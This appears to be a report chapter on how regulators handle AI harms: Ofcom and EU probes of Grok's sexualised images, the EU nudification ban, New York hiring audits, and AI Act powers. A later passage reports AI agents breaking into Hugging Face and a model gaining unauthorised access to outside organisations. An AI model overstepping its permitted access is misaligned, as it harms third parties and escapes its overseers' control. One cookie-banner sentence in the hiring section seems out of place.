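Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes where the investigation stood in October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving the user was an adult. X fixed this at once, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its investigation of the duties that specifically protect children, without making findings on them, and continued investigating X's duties on illegal content. It had not issued the provisional decision that must come before a final one, and said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

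The investigation covers X but not xAI, because of a gap in the Online Safety Act that Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February. The Act mainly regulates services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things isn't covered.

If a man asks Grok, in a reply on X, to put a colleague in a bikini, other users can see the picture, so X must assess the risk and remove illegal images. If he makes the same request in Grok's separate app, the picture may appear only on his own screen, and the Act generally won't cover it. If the picture is pornographic, the Act does apply, but the relevant duty is to keep children out with age checks. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site for inadequate age checks.

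Outside tests kept finding problems in the part of Grok that Ofcom could hardly reach. AI Forensics had reported explicit images from Grok's own website and app. On 3 February, Reuters published tests in which its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and told it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited the Reuters finding in October, although the tests covered Grok only as it was in January.

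The ICO's powers come from data protection law and apply whether or not anyone else saw the picture. Its investigation includes xAI and covers both how the company developed Grok and how people used it.

### The risk reports that left out Grok

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish a version of their annual risk reports, so outsiders can check some of what they assessed. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one report, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

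The omission isn't automatically a violation, because X could argue that Grok is a separate service. But after studying the legal and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. The earliest report may be weak evidence of a violation, since Grok launched only in November 2023, but the omission is harder to excuse in the later two.

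The Commission is also investigating whether X sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features. Because the Commission must know whether it received one, any dispute is likely to be about whether the features had the "critical impact" on X's risks that makes an assessment mandatory.

Nobody could have done Vergnolle's analysis with X's British risk assessment. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom declined to tell a member of the public whether X had submitted one. It added that platforms must complete an assessment but have to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks.

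### A new ban, eleven months later

While the Commission investigated X under existing law, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on AI "nudification" to a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell AI systems made to create non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, or systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such material. The ban also applies to people who use an AI system professionally, but only if they use it to create such material, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

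The AI Act's ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement. However, the Commission's AI Office will probably handle Grok, because it supervises AI products made by the developer of the underlying model and those built into very large platforms.

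The EU ban applies whether or not other people see the image, so it closes the kind of gap that limited Ofcom. A breach will be easier to prove when a site advertises undressing, because the advertising largely shows the site's purpose. With a general image generator, the tester still has to measure how often its safeguards fail.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, working for Green members of the European Parliament, found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online that afternoon. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but anyone can repeat the check and compare the results with this baseline. The Commission said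 it had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these tools.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the ones it had. The dates partly support her, since lawmakers negotiated the ban, passed it and brought it into force before the Commission decided its case. But the ban also covers small sites that the Digital Services Act's risk duties don't, so it doesn't merely duplicate those duties.

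### New York's missing hiring audits

Regulators had plenty of Grok's images to look at, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, gave outside testers almost nothing to examine. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

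In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, a score that counts for no more than a recruiter's opinion of the interview can fall outside that definition. An employer with no published audit may therefore be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no tool at all, and investigators can't tell which from its website.

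The 18 audits are consistent with either high or low compliance. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 20 had to publish an audit and nearly all did, but if half of the employers used them, only about 9% of those complied. A missing reject button is much better evidence, because the crawler can at least detect that the site has a consent banner and sets cookies.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the software's score carries enough weight for the law to apply, and they have a reason to decide that it doesn't. Publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. The city's fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day can count as a separate violation.

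In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of how New York City enforces the law. The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because job candidates seldom know that software rejected them. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the right department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

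The department had evidently missed a lot, but the auditors still called the cases they found "potential". To confirm a case, the employer has to disclose which tool it uses and how much the score counts. The city could start by asking the same 32 companies.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand a developer's documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access through an API or more direct means, including source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw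 it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Such an evaluation could give independent testers the same access as an invited audit, without the company's invitation. Outsiders also have new ways to raise concerns with the Commission. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool, staff and others who work with a developer can report confidentially, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

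The first known use of these powers followed security incidents rather than an outside test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions to OpenAI followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and those to Anthropic followed one of its models gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

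On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. A formal investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

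Lawyers also disagree about whether the law applies, and some point to an exemption for research, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Act generally excludes testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and this exclusion may cover the OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the break-in. It may not cover the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in July. The law's purpose is also an argument for applying it, because a rule about models escaping human control would miss many of the worst cases if it applied only from the day of release.

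### Which failures outsiders find

Outsiders found Grok's failures because Grok's public output contained the evidence, but the agents' messages and reasoning were on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could detect an intruder on its servers and cut it off, so the victim of an attack can be an important outside witness. But Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own logs how or why the agents had come to cooperate.

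Two disclosed incidents don't show how many others companies have kept quiet. A regulator that relies on disclosure will tend to investigate the companies that look hardest for incidents and report the most, because a company that never examines its agents' logs has nothing to disclose. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents should help, but it still depends on the company noticing them. For this kind of failure, the whistleblower channel may be more useful than the complaint tool, since employees can see logs that customers can't.

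### How long it took

Times in the table run from the first published finding, which for Grok is the Reuters count of 2 January. For Vanity Fair, they run from noyb's complaint.

| Case | First formal step | First change by the company | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Ofcom | 10 days | About a week | None after 11 months |
| Grok, European Commission | 24 days | About a week | None after 11 months |
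| Google and Safari | Not public | Same day | 6 months |
| GoodRx | Not public | Days | Almost 3 years |
| Children's apps, New Mexico | 5 months | About a year | 3 years 8 months |
| Vanity Fair's French website | 21 months | Within 2 years 7 months | Almost 6 years |

Regulators opened the Grok cases unusually fast, probably because the harm was obvious and politicians were demanding action. X changed its product about as quickly as the tracking companies that came under heavy press attention. Nothing suggests that the final decisions will come as quickly. The Commission took two years to reach the €120 million fine in its earlier case against X, and at that pace it would decide the Grok case in early 2028.

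These are prominent cases, so the typical delay may differ. The Safari case was also easier to finish because Google settled. In the OpenAI case, about three months passed between the break-in and the first public report of the Commission's questions.

Delay may harm AI cases more than web tracking cases. The CNIL could return to Vanity Fair's website in 2025 and record a new violation. But Ofcom first tested Grok's account on X in February, after xAI had changed it, and no later test can show how the January version would have responded. For that period, the regulators depend on X's own records and on images that outsiders saved at the time.
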